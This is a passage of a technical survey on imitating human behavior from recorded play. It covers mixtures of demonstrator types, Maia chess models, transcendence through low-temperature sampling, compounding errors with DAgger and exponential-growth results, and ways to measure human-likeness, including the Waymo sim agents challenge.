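Most action codes learned in practice mix the action with the scene, and they tend to capture large movements better than small ones. A brief hesitation or a small mouse correction changes little on the screen, so a code with limited capacity will usually lose it before it loses a jump or a turn. The experiments on remedies measured action errors and task scores, mostly with trained agents as demonstrators, so they do not show whether a better code would keep such details of human play.

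A mixed code can also give the agent habits that no demonstrator had. For example, if cows in the few labeled clips happened to walk left whenever the player turned left, the decoder may translate "cow walks left" as "turn left." The agent would then turn left whenever it predicts that a cow will walk left.

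## What a policy trained on many different people imitates

Even with a perfect record of every action, a policy trained on thousands of people would not imitate any one of them. Behavioral cloning lowers the loss by matching how often the demonstrators took each action in a given situation. If the demonstrators fall into types, such as builders and miners in Minecraft, the best possible clone is a mixture:

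π(a | h) = Σ P(i | h) πᵢ(a | h).

Here h is the history of everything the policy has received so far, πᵢ is the policy of type i, and P(i | h) is the probability that a recording with this history shows someone of type i. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models that learn from many writers.

Suppose that 70 percent of the recorded play comes from builders and 30 percent from miners, and that each choice is between placing a block and digging. Builders place a block with probability 0.8, and miners do so with probability 0.1. With no history, the policy places a block with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which matches neither group.

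Once the agent has dug a few times, its history looks more like a miner's. After n digs in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(miner) = 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Digs so far | Probability of a miner | Probability of digging next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

### Sampling, taking the likeliest action, and forgetting

An agent can sample its actions, which means drawing each one at random with the probability the policy gives it. If its first few actions happen to be digs, further digging becomes more likely, and the agent soon plays like a miner. With a full memory, the agent ends up playing like a miner in about 30 percent of long runs and like a builder in about 70 percent, the same proportions as in the data.

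If the agent always takes the most likely action instead, it starts by placing a block, which has a probability of 0.59. That raises the probability of a builder to 0.95, and the agent goes on placing blocks forever. It never imitates a miner, and it doesn't play like a builder either, because a builder places ten blocks in a row only 11 percent of the time.

A setting called the temperature, τ, covers the range in between. The agent raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent samples from the policy unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of placing the first block rises from 0.59 to 0.67, and near 0 the agent almost always takes the most likely action.

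Models are commonly tested on the share of human actions they predict correctly, which favors always guessing the most likely action. At the first choice, always guessing "place" is right 59 percent of the time, while sampling from the policy is right only 52 percent of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes this kind of test because it misses the natural variability of human decisions.

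The agent's behavior also depends on how much it remembers. If it remembers only its latest choice, it digs again after a dig with probability 0.66 and places another block after placing one with probability 0.76, however long it has been playing. It therefore switches back and forth between acting like a builder and acting like a miner, and digs about 41 times in 100 choices. A builder would dig about 20 times and a miner about 90, so almost no demonstrator would produce such a record, even though each choice in it is ordinary.

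VPT's context of about six seconds is far shorter than a mining trip. The screen partly makes up for the short context, because a tunnel or a half-built house shows what the player has been doing. FDM-1's much longer context should reduce this kind of drift.

### Chess models of skill levels and individuals

A policy that receives the player's identity as input doesn't have to infer it from the history. Chess is a good place to test this because the free site Lichess stores every move along with the players' names and ratings. A rating is a number calculated from a player's results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the time.

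In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict people's chess moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network was most accurate for players in or near its own band, where it predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves. The network for the 1900 band predicted only 46 percent of the moves of players in the 1100 band.

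Weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, which people often use as easier opponents, matched at most 41 percent of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Making a program play worse is therefore very different from making it play like a weaker person. Maia also captures some typical mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time even when the player blunders badly.

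Later models cover all skill levels with one network. *Maia-2* (2024) adapts its predictions to the ratings of both players. Its successor, Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, predicts 57.1 percent of moves. It converts a rating k into a list of numbers that lies between two learned lists:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) e(weak) + (k/5000) e(strong).

A user can thus change the level of play that the network imitates by changing one number.

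Past moves still help predict a player's next move. Including the last six moves by each player raised the original Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Maia-3 also improved substantially when given seven past positions, but increasing the number to 31 brought no significant further gain. Monroe and colleagues suggest that past moves may reveal a player's plans and weaknesses.

Researchers can also model individuals. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned Maia on the games of single players, which raised its accuracy at predicting their moves by more than 4 percentage points on average. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the personal models identified the player 98 percent of the time. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

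*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning begins to help only after about 5,000 games per player. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from a model of similar players and can adapt to a new player with as few as 20 games.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether separate models of eight elite players would play each other as the real people do. Each model learned only from its player's games against people outside the group. Hanna compared more than a million simulated games with 1,609 real games between the eight. One way of personalizing the models mainly made the mix of wins, draws and losses more realistic, and another mainly made the choice of openings more realistic. With the second method, the correct matching of models to players fit the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible matchings. The simulated games still differed from the real ones,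 so the models had captured only part of how these people play each other.

VPT's main policies don't take the player's skill level or identity as input. Developers could supply a video's channel name, but web videos rarely come with a skill rating like those used in chess.

### Playing better than the demonstrators

The Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 plays better than they do. Its Lichess profile shows a rating of 1510 in rapid games. Anderson and colleagues compare playing against it to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players." The network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so it doesn't make mistakes that only a few players would make.

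Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 60 percent of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two never make. The mixture of their play gives the good move a probability of 0.6 and each mistake about 0.13. An agent that samples from this mixture plays the good move 60 percent of the time, as the players do, but an agent that picks the most likely move always plays the good one.

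In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define transcendence as a model outperforming everyone who produced its training data. They prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't achieve this if every demonstrator has the same weight in every situation, because the model's average reward is then the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. Sampling at a low temperature can achieve it because it works like a majority vote.

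Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three networks on transcripts of Lichess games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. The third did not exceed the players it learned from. They think that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to average out. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits in positions common enough to compare, but most middlegame positions were too rare to include.

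For the weakest network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a vote helps most in positions where a player might blunder.

Voting can also make play worse. If all three players make the same mistake 60 percent of the time, an agent that always picks the most likely move will make it every time. Abreu and colleagues point out that people without expertise often share misconceptions, but they tested voting with simulated experts whose errors were independent. A language model trained on statements from 100 such experts, each correct on about 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

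They describe another way to improve performance, which works even at a temperature of 1. Suppose builders succeed at 90 percent of building tasks and 30 percent of mining tasks, and the reverse is true of miners. If builders make 90 percent of the building footage and miners make 90 percent of the mining footage, a policy that imitates the mixture succeeds at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent of tasks of either kind. A single demonstrator given equal numbers of building and mining tasks succeeds at 60 percent. This works only if people tend to record what they are good at.

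At a low temperature, a chess model might play only moves that many 1000-rated players would choose, even though few of those players would get through a whole game without a blunder. This kind of voting can improve play only so far, because it can only pick moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. VPT's policy samples its actions, so it doesn't benefit from voting, though it may benefit from people recording what they do well.

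### When people know something the video does not show

The mixture formula uses past actions as evidence about the person in the recording. This is correct for a recording, because the demonstrator chose every action. When the agent acts, it chose the past actions itself, so they are not evidence of what a demonstrator knew.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't show how he knows. A model trained on them learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. The paper calls this a self-delusion.

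The error can keep an agent from learning from its results. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Write θ for the best machine, a for the agent's choice and o for the result. A model that treats its own choice as the demonstrator's computes

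P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The correct calculation leaves out the probability of the choice:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a),

where do(a) means that the agent chose a without knowing θ.

Suppose the agent plays machine 3 first and loses. In the first calculation, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the others gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3, when it should fall to 1/13.

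Ortega and colleagues ran each calculation three times for 20 rounds. With the first calculation, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only 5 times. With the second calculation, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

But the correction would be harmful in the Minecraft example. Builders and miners differ only in their preferences, and the game responds to both in the same way, so the results of an action don't help tell them apart. If the agent ignored its own choices, the weights would stay at 70 and 30 percent, and it would dig with probability 0.41 at every step. An agent that uses its own actions as evidence develops a consistent style when the demonstrators differ in preferences, but becomes falsely confident when they differ in knowledge.

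Web videos probably contain both kinds of difference. A Minecraft player may dig straight down because he looked up where the diamonds are. VPT's policy sees the effects of its past actions in the frames, though it doesn't receive the actions themselves. If the agent digs a deep shaft by chance, its view resembles recordings of people who knew where to dig, so it may keep digging where there are no diamonds. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the observations already contain most of what the demonstrator knew.

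Practice with feedback can correct the problem. In Ortega and colleagues' training scheme, the agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what he would have done in the same situation. Recordings can't provide this feedback. If the agent opens box 1 and the person in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 1. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning the correct behavior from recordings alone an open problem when the recordings depend on unknown hidden facts.

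Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues also found, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), that practice helps. On several simulated control tasks, agents that practiced used the history to work out the hidden fact. Agents trained only on recordings did worse with the history than without it, often because they kept repeating their past actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues for training on recordings first, since learning the structure of a task takes a lot of data, and then using a smaller amount of practice to remove the delusion.

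### Who appears in the videos

Each person's weight in the mixture is proportional to the amount of footage they upload. Someone who uploads 500 hours counts 500 times as much as someone who uploads one hour, and someone who never uploads doesn't count at all. The same rule applies to players who cheat or wreck other people's buildings. Suppose 70 percent of players are miners, but builders make 70 percent of the footage. A perfect clone would place a block at its first choice with probability 0.59, while a randomly chosen player would do so with probability 0.31.

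People who publish videos may also play differently when they expect an audience. They may explain what they are doing and choose projects that look good. They may also cut failures and dull stretches before uploading, so a policy trained on the videos can't learn from those parts.

Developers then select from what people publish. Baker and colleagues list about 30 search terms for VPT, including "minecraft survival for dummies" and "minecraft survival tutorial series." Many of the terms are for tutorials, beginners' guides or first episodes, and all but three are in English. The videos probably overrepresent early play and people demonstrating how to do things properly. VPT's filter for logos and faces also rejected a whole video if fewer than 80 percent of its sampled frames passed, so the data should include few people who keep a camera on themselves throughout.

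The paid players did not play for viewers, so they can be compared with the web players, but only to a limited extent. The policy's loss on the paid players' recordings rose during training, and Baker and colleagues say one possible reason is that they played differently. Visual differences could also explain the rise, so it doesn't measure how unusual the web players are. The paid players also weren't a random sample of Minecraft players. Baker and colleagues picked the first ten at random from people who answered a job posting within a day, and later added more applicants and people current players recommended.

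To measure directly how published video differs from ordinary play, researchers could record everything a random sample of players do and compare it with what people publish. Lichess comes closer to this for chess, since it stores ordinary games whether or not anyone thinks they are worth watching. Without such a comparison for video, a policy could match its training data perfectly and still seem unusual next to ordinary players.

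## How errors build up once the agent acts on its own

A cloned policy learns only from situations people got into, but when it acts, its own choices affect what it sees next. If a Minecraft agent misjudges a jump and lands in a ravine, it sees a view that few players recorded. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, which may take it somewhere even less familiar. Researchers use the term "covariate shift" for this difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent encounters.

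Even without covariate shift, rare mistakes add up quickly at 20 frames a second. Suppose the policy makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of frames, independently each time. A minute has 1,200 frames, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999^1200 = 0.70.

To bring this down to 1 percent, the policy could make only one mistake in about 120,000 frames. Many mistakes are harmless, such as swinging at the air for a twentieth of a second. The damage from a mistake depends on what the agent does afterward.

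### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a limit on this damage. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the demonstrator visits at step t, the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's with probability εₜ. The average of εₜ over the T steps is ε.

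Until its first mistake, the policy is where the demonstrator would be, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. The recordings guarantee nothing about what happens next. In the worst case, that step and all later ones cost 1 each, for a total of T − t + 1. The extra cost compared with the demonstrator is therefore at most

Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε.

Doubling the episode length quadruples this limit. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 40 for an episode of 200 steps (ten seconds) and 160 for one of 400 steps (twenty seconds). At 1,000 steps or more, it is no better than assuming that every step goes wrong.

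Some tasks really do behave this way. Suppose a policy that is typing a letter hits Caps Lock by accident at one step in a thousand and never notices. Each accident reverses the setting until the next one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for a prediction task whose errors carry over in the same way:

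T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε.

Over 1,200 steps, the policy would press Caps Lock by accident only 1.2 times on average, but it would spend an average of 373 steps with Caps Lock on the wrong setting. A person would notice the capitals and press the key again, but the recordings may contain few examples of this correction because people rarely make the mistake.

### Asking the expert about the agent's own situations

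Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger method adds the missing situations to the training data. A policy first learns from the demonstrator's recordings. It then acts, and the demonstrator says what he would have done in each situation it reached. A new policy trains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

If a policy's mistake rate is ε in the situations it meets itself, the extra cost is at most

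uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterward. If a person would fix the Caps Lock setting within a second, u is 20, and the limit for a minute of typing is 20 × 1,200 × 0.001 = 24 steps. When nobody can undo a mistake, such as falling into lava, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps by a human expert didn't stop the cloned controller from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the controller never fell off.

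In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the recordings never showed how to get past one at close range. With DAgger, Mario learned to get unstuck and covered about 70 percent of an average stage.

Developers can't use DAgger with web video alone, because the players who uploaded it aren't available to say what they would have done in the situations the agent reaches. An inverse dynamics model can't replace those players, because it would infer the agent's own actions from the footage rather than what a person would have done.

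### When errors stay small and when they explode

Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the log loss, the −ln π loss that VPT's policy minimizes. Over a whole episode, this loss adds up to

Σ −ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) = −ln [π(a₁ | o₁) × … × π(a_T | o₁, …, o_T)].

The product in brackets is the probability that the policy makes every choice the demonstrator made. A low total loss therefore means the policy would probably complete the whole episode without a mistake.

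Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent his policy exactly. With n recorded episodes, the chance of any mistake in an episode is at most about c/n, where c depends on the range of policies the network can represent and not directly on T. A mistake adds at most T to an episode's cost, so the expected extra cost is at most about cT/n. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's T² bound because longer episodes also provide more training examples. The mistake rate per step falls to about c/(nT), and T² × c/(nT) is again cT/n. If the demonstrator varies his choices, as people do, the error shrinks more slowly as recordings are added.

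Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that when actions are continuous, a policy can be very close to the demonstrator on average and still never match him exactly. For example, it might steer 10.001 degrees where he steered 10. The earlier guarantees require exact matches, so they don't apply to such a policy.

They also prove that errors can grow exponentially, even in an environment where disturbances die out by themselves. For certain tasks, the agent's error when it acts for T steps is at least a constant multiple of 1.05ᵀ times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

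The reason resembles the difficulty of reversing a car with a trailer. If every recording shows a driver reversing in a perfectly straight line, the recordings don't show which way to turn the wheel when the trailer starts to swing. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simplified version with a single number x, the distance off course:

xₜ₊₁ = ±ρxₜ + uₜ.

The policy has no information about the sign, and ρ is greater than 1. If it corrects in proportion to the error, with uₜ = kxₜ, each step multiplies the error by k + ρ or k − ρ. With ρ = 1.05, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least 1.05, whatever k is. Choosing k = −1.05 removes the error in one step if the sign is plus, but more than doubles it at each step if the sign is minus. In this version, the error would grow even if the policy did nothing, but the full proof uses more dimensions to get the same conflict in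 a stable environment.

The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the present situation, have no memory, and add the same kind of noise everywhere. It also requires recordings that stay close to one path. If the demonstrator's recordings cover a wide enough region around the usual path, ordinary cloning keeps error growth moderate. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some tasks in unstable environments, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth.

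| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with length T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed mistake rate per step on the recordings | At most T² |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Separate actions, log loss, a network that can match the demonstrator | At most T, for a fixed number of recorded episodes |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, narrow recordings | Continuous actions, smooth policy without memory | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
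| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread-out recordings | Continuous actions, smooth policy, a demonstrator who steadies the system | At most T², for a fixed error per step |

VPT and FDM-1 don't fit exactly into any row. Their keypresses are discrete actions, and they make mouse movements discrete too by sorting them into bins. But Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error from binning can also grow exponentially. The assumption that the network can match the demonstrator is also doubtful, since VPT's policy receives a shrunken version of the screen the player saw. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that a learner that can't match the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment to find out what its mistakes lead to.

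### How learning from video adds to the problem

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that giving a cloned policy more information can make it act worse. The previous action is a common culprit, as in the habit that Yue and colleagues tested for. If a player changes keys once every 20 frames, a policy that always repeats the last action is right 95 percent of the time on the recording, but in the game it never starts anything new.

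*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) reports that adding past frames improved predictions of actions in new demonstrations but lowered the agent's reward. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because it would have made those predictions worse. VPT's policy could also learn to copy its past actions, even though it doesn't receive them as input, because a few frames of video often reveal them.

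*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measures the habit by testing how well the previous action alone predicts the next one in the agent's rollouts, then dividing that by the same measure for the demonstrations. A ratio above 1 means the agent depends on its last action more than the expert did, and a ratio below 1 means less. People also repeat actions, as when they hold a key down, so an agent that copied them faithfully would do the same and score close to 1.

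One way to prevent action copying is to hide the past from the policy. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) left out past frames for this reason. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained with the car's past positions hidden in half of the examples. But an agent without a memory can't recover from some mistakes. VPT's agent has only about six seconds of context, so if it falls into a cave, it can lose all record of the house it was building.

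With a longer memory, an agent can encounter an unfamiliar history even when the current frame is familiar. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about a thousand possible histories of ten steps and a million of twenty. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated task where a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons and has to remember how many it has pressed. Adding a training loss that forced the policy's image network to predict the number of presses made its count more accurate on new expert recordings. But in the policy's own rollouts, the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. *BPP* concludes that the bottleneck is the range of histories in the recordings, not the network or the training loss.

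Errors in inferred actions can also accumulate. If an agent's turns are each one degree off in a random direction, its heading will typically be about 10 degrees off after 100 turns. If a biased labeler has taught it to turn one degree too far left each time, its heading will be 100 degrees off. An agent that watches the screen can correct some of this error, but it learned its corrections from the same labels.

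Footage of recoveries may be scarce if people cut their failures before uploading. But ordinary players make far more mistakes than Mario's planning program did, and 70,000 hours of their play must include many falls and many ways of recovering from them. The theory suggests that this variety is useful, so training only on the most skilled play might produce an agent that is worse at recovering.

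Delay also differs between training and acting. Recordings already include the player's reaction time, since each keypress responds to something that was on the screen a moment earlier. When the agent acts, capturing the screen, running the network and sending the action add further delay. If the agent is turning at 90 degrees a second, an extra tenth of a second carries it 9 degrees too far, and it may overshoot again when it turns back.

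Standard Intelligence notes that FDM-1's training data contained no lag. The company therefore placed its processors and test computers in the same region and wrote its own software for sending inputs, which cut the time from screen capture to action to 11 milliseconds, about a third of a frame at 30 frames a second. On a slower connection, FDM-1 would act with delays that its training data didn't cover.

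### Remedies with test results

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that robot policies that receive a long history failed substantially less often when trained on more demonstrations. The number needed depended on the difficulty of the movement and the design of the network. Yue and colleagues found that more data and larger networks also made game policies respond more to the screen. But the new data has to include new situations, as the nearly identical kart laps show.

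Policies with less memory sometimes perform better. *WorldToken* (2026) compared policies with different context lengths on simulated robot tasks. Prediction error fell as the context grew to ten observations, but policies that used five had the highest success rate. The errors for each length were measured on different excerpts of the recordings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they would have been a poor guide to which policy to use.

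Sobol Mark and colleagues keep the long memory but put less into it. A vision-language model picks out a few important past frames, such as the moment the robot presses a button, and the policy receives only those. So a robot that misses a button twice before hitting it has the same history as one that hits it the first time. On real robots, the success rate was up to 70 percent higher than the best alternative's. A developer must define the important events for each task, which would be hard for an agent meant to do anything a computer user might do.

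Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and carry out part or all of it before taking a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated version of their hard case. With ordinary cloning, the policy's error when acting rose during training while its loss on held-out recordings fell, and random controls eventually did better than the policy. Policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error.

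Predicting actions in chunks also makes the policy rely less on misleading cues in the history. In the password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues tested how well a classifier could read the number of presses from the policy's internal features. The classifier's error was 7.2 times as large on the policy's own rollouts as on expert recordings when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as large when it predicted 50.

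Carrying out a long chunk makes the agent behave less like a human. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 lasts two and a half seconds, and an agent that ignores the screen for that long can't react to a zombie as a player would. But much of the benefit of long chunks seems to come from predicting them. Policies that trained on chunks of 50 but executed only 10 actions before looking again still did much better than those that trained on chunks of 10.

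Developers who record their own demonstrations can also collect corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines action chunks with demonstrations that deliberately explore more of the environment. For example, a program might nudge the controls at random while a person drives, so that the recordings show the person steering back. This spreads the data around the usual path, as the theory requires. Developers can't add such corrections to videos already published, but they could fine-tune the agent on a small set of recordings made this way.

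A policy can also train on the predicted consequences of its own choices. Praveen and colleagues do this in ReLAP by running the policy's action codes through a frozen forward model and comparing its predictions with the video. But the forward model is also learned, so its predictions may also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. ReLAP still succeeded much less often on altered versions of its test tasks, so this kind of training doesn't remove covariate shift.

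### Clumsy failure and competent but unhuman behavior

Drift usually makes an agent clumsy. It walks into a wall, types in capitals or stands beside an obstacle until time runs out. Another agent might cross the same level without a mistake, but turn at a constant speed and never stop to look around. Judges could identify both as machines, and D(agent‖people) could be high for both, but only the first agent has failed at the task.

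Clumsy failure often comes from situations missing from the data, while competent but unhuman behavior can come from removing idle frames, always choosing the most likely action, or later training for reward. To tell these causes apart, researchers could start the policy at many points in human recordings and compare its action probabilities with what people did next. If they match at first but the agent's behavior becomes less human the longer it runs, drift is the likely cause. If they differ from the start, collecting more examples of recovery probably won't fix the problem.

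Training an agent to recover from its mistakes can also make it behave less like a human. In the Mario experiment, the corrections came from a planning program with full access to the state of the game, so DAgger taught the agent to recover the way that program would. A person correcting a Minecraft agent might likewise show it the most efficient way out of a ravine, even though in his own game he would have spent a minute looking for ore.

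## Measuring how human-like the resulting behavior is

Researchers measure human-likeness in five main ways. They test how well a policy predicts people's next actions, compare the results of its play with those of human play, calculate the distance between its paths and human paths, train a classifier to distinguish its behavior from human behavior, or ask people to judge how human-like it seems. A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

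### Predicting the next action

One test of human-likeness is how well the policy predicts people's actions in recordings it has not trained on. At each step, the policy receives what the person had seen so far. The score is either how often its most likely action matches the person's or how much probability it gave to the person's action. McIlroy-Young and colleagues scored the Maia chess networks on how often they matched human players' moves. *CogniPlay* (2025), a proposal for a human-like game-playing program, warns that such a score measures similarity but isn't enough by itself to show human-likeness.

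A high score for predicting human actions can mislead, partly because the policy never acts during the test, so the score doesn't measure how it would handle the results of its own mistakes. A low score can also mislead. If a person plays rock-paper-scissors at random, even a perfect imitator would predict only a third of their moves on average.

### Comparing the results of play

Researchers can also let the agent play and count what happens, as Baker and colleagues did with VPT's crafting rates. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft did this with Bleeding Edge, an online game in which two teams of four fight each other. Each player starts a match by crossing a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch players onto the main map. The researchers cloned a policy from 9,875 hours of human play and ran it 1,000 times from this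 starting area.

The agent preferred the middle pad, as people do. But it reached a pad in only 56 percent of runs, while a good player can reach one in about ten seconds. Jelley and colleagues suspect the low rate comes from a mismatch between training and testing, because the recordings covered 13 characters while the test used one, and the agent began each run with an empty memory.

They then fine-tuned the policy on 300 successful human runs, 100 for each pad. The fine-tuned policy reached a pad 89 percent of the time, but it also chose the three pads more evenly than before. If people nearly always reach a pad, fine-tuning made the policy's success rate more human-like and its choice of pads less so.

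In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) compared how people and an agent played the same game, using a policy cloned from 7,907 hours of play. They measured how often players took each of two available options, such as attacking a nearby enemy or running away. Some of the 123 people were much more willing to fight than others, but the agent rarely fought, and nearly all of its 116 runs looked alike. People using one character played alone about 44 percent of the time, while the agent played alone about 70 percent of the time.

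The comparison is slightly uneven because the agent's runs lasted one minute each, while the human figures come from whole games. Still, we would expect this lack of variety from a policy whose memory, 128 frames in this case, is too short for it to follow one player's style consistently.

### Distances between paths

To compare an agent's paths (sequences of positions or actions) with people's, researchers choose one distance for single paths and another for collections of paths. For single paths, *MIMIC-D* (2025), a study of robots that work together, uses the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, if neither turns back. For collections, the study uses the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which is the least movement needed to turn one collection into the other.

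These choices can hide human traits. Dynamic time warping, another common distance, stretches or compresses time to line up two paths as well as possible. If a person's hand moves through positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and the agent's moves through 0, 1, 2, the distance is zero even though only the person paused.

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen et al., 2025) used this distance to score simulated robot hands. A random agent scores 0, and an agent that is as close to people as people are to one another scores 1. One agent, which picked from short action sequences learned from people, scored 0.92 for its actions in a hammering task, although it never drove the nail in.

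A policy can also take each action as often as people do, but in an order no person would. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) therefore measured how far action sequences of several lengths were from human ones in the shooting game Counter-Strike. The distance was at least 4.5 for the best clone at every length, and less than 1 for human play.

#### The Waymo challenge

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge applies this kind of measurement to the simulated road users that developers need to test self-driving cars. In the paper of the same name, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) define realism as matching "the full distribution of human behavior." The simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, at ten steps a second (*UniMM*, 2025).

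The scoring program uses the 32 versions to estimate probabilities for quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest object, and whether a vehicle leaves the road. It then checks the probability assigned to what really happened. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine such quantities, with extra weight on collisions. The weighted result lies between 0 and 1.

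Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score 1. Suppose drivers stop at a certain yellow light half the time. A perfect simulator stops in about 16 of its 32 versions, so it gives a probability of only about 0.5 to whatever the real driver did. A simulator that always stops gives a probability of 1 when the driver stopped and 0 when he drove on. The score uses the logarithm of the probability, so it heavily penalizes probabilities near zero.

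SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, shows what a poor imitator scores. It got 0.653 on the 2024 test, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). On the 2025 test, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for its own model and 0.7855 for SMART-R1, the highest score it discusses. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports that the 2023 winner scored only 0.5168, but much of the rise since then may come from changes in the scoring. The 2025 version has new weights and an added term for running red lights, according to *RLFTSim* (2026).

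A high realism score doesn't imply good driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared an imitation policy trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mainly by practicing against copies of themselves. The imitation policy had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. Agents that practiced without any pull toward human data scored 0.68. The eight-second limit probably helps the imitation policy, because its errors have little time to build up.

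Realism also differs from accurate prediction. In the 2023 contest, the entry with the lowest prediction error did not have the highest realism score. Prediction error was measured using whichever of an entry's versions came closest to the recorded paths.

### Training a classifier to tell people from agents

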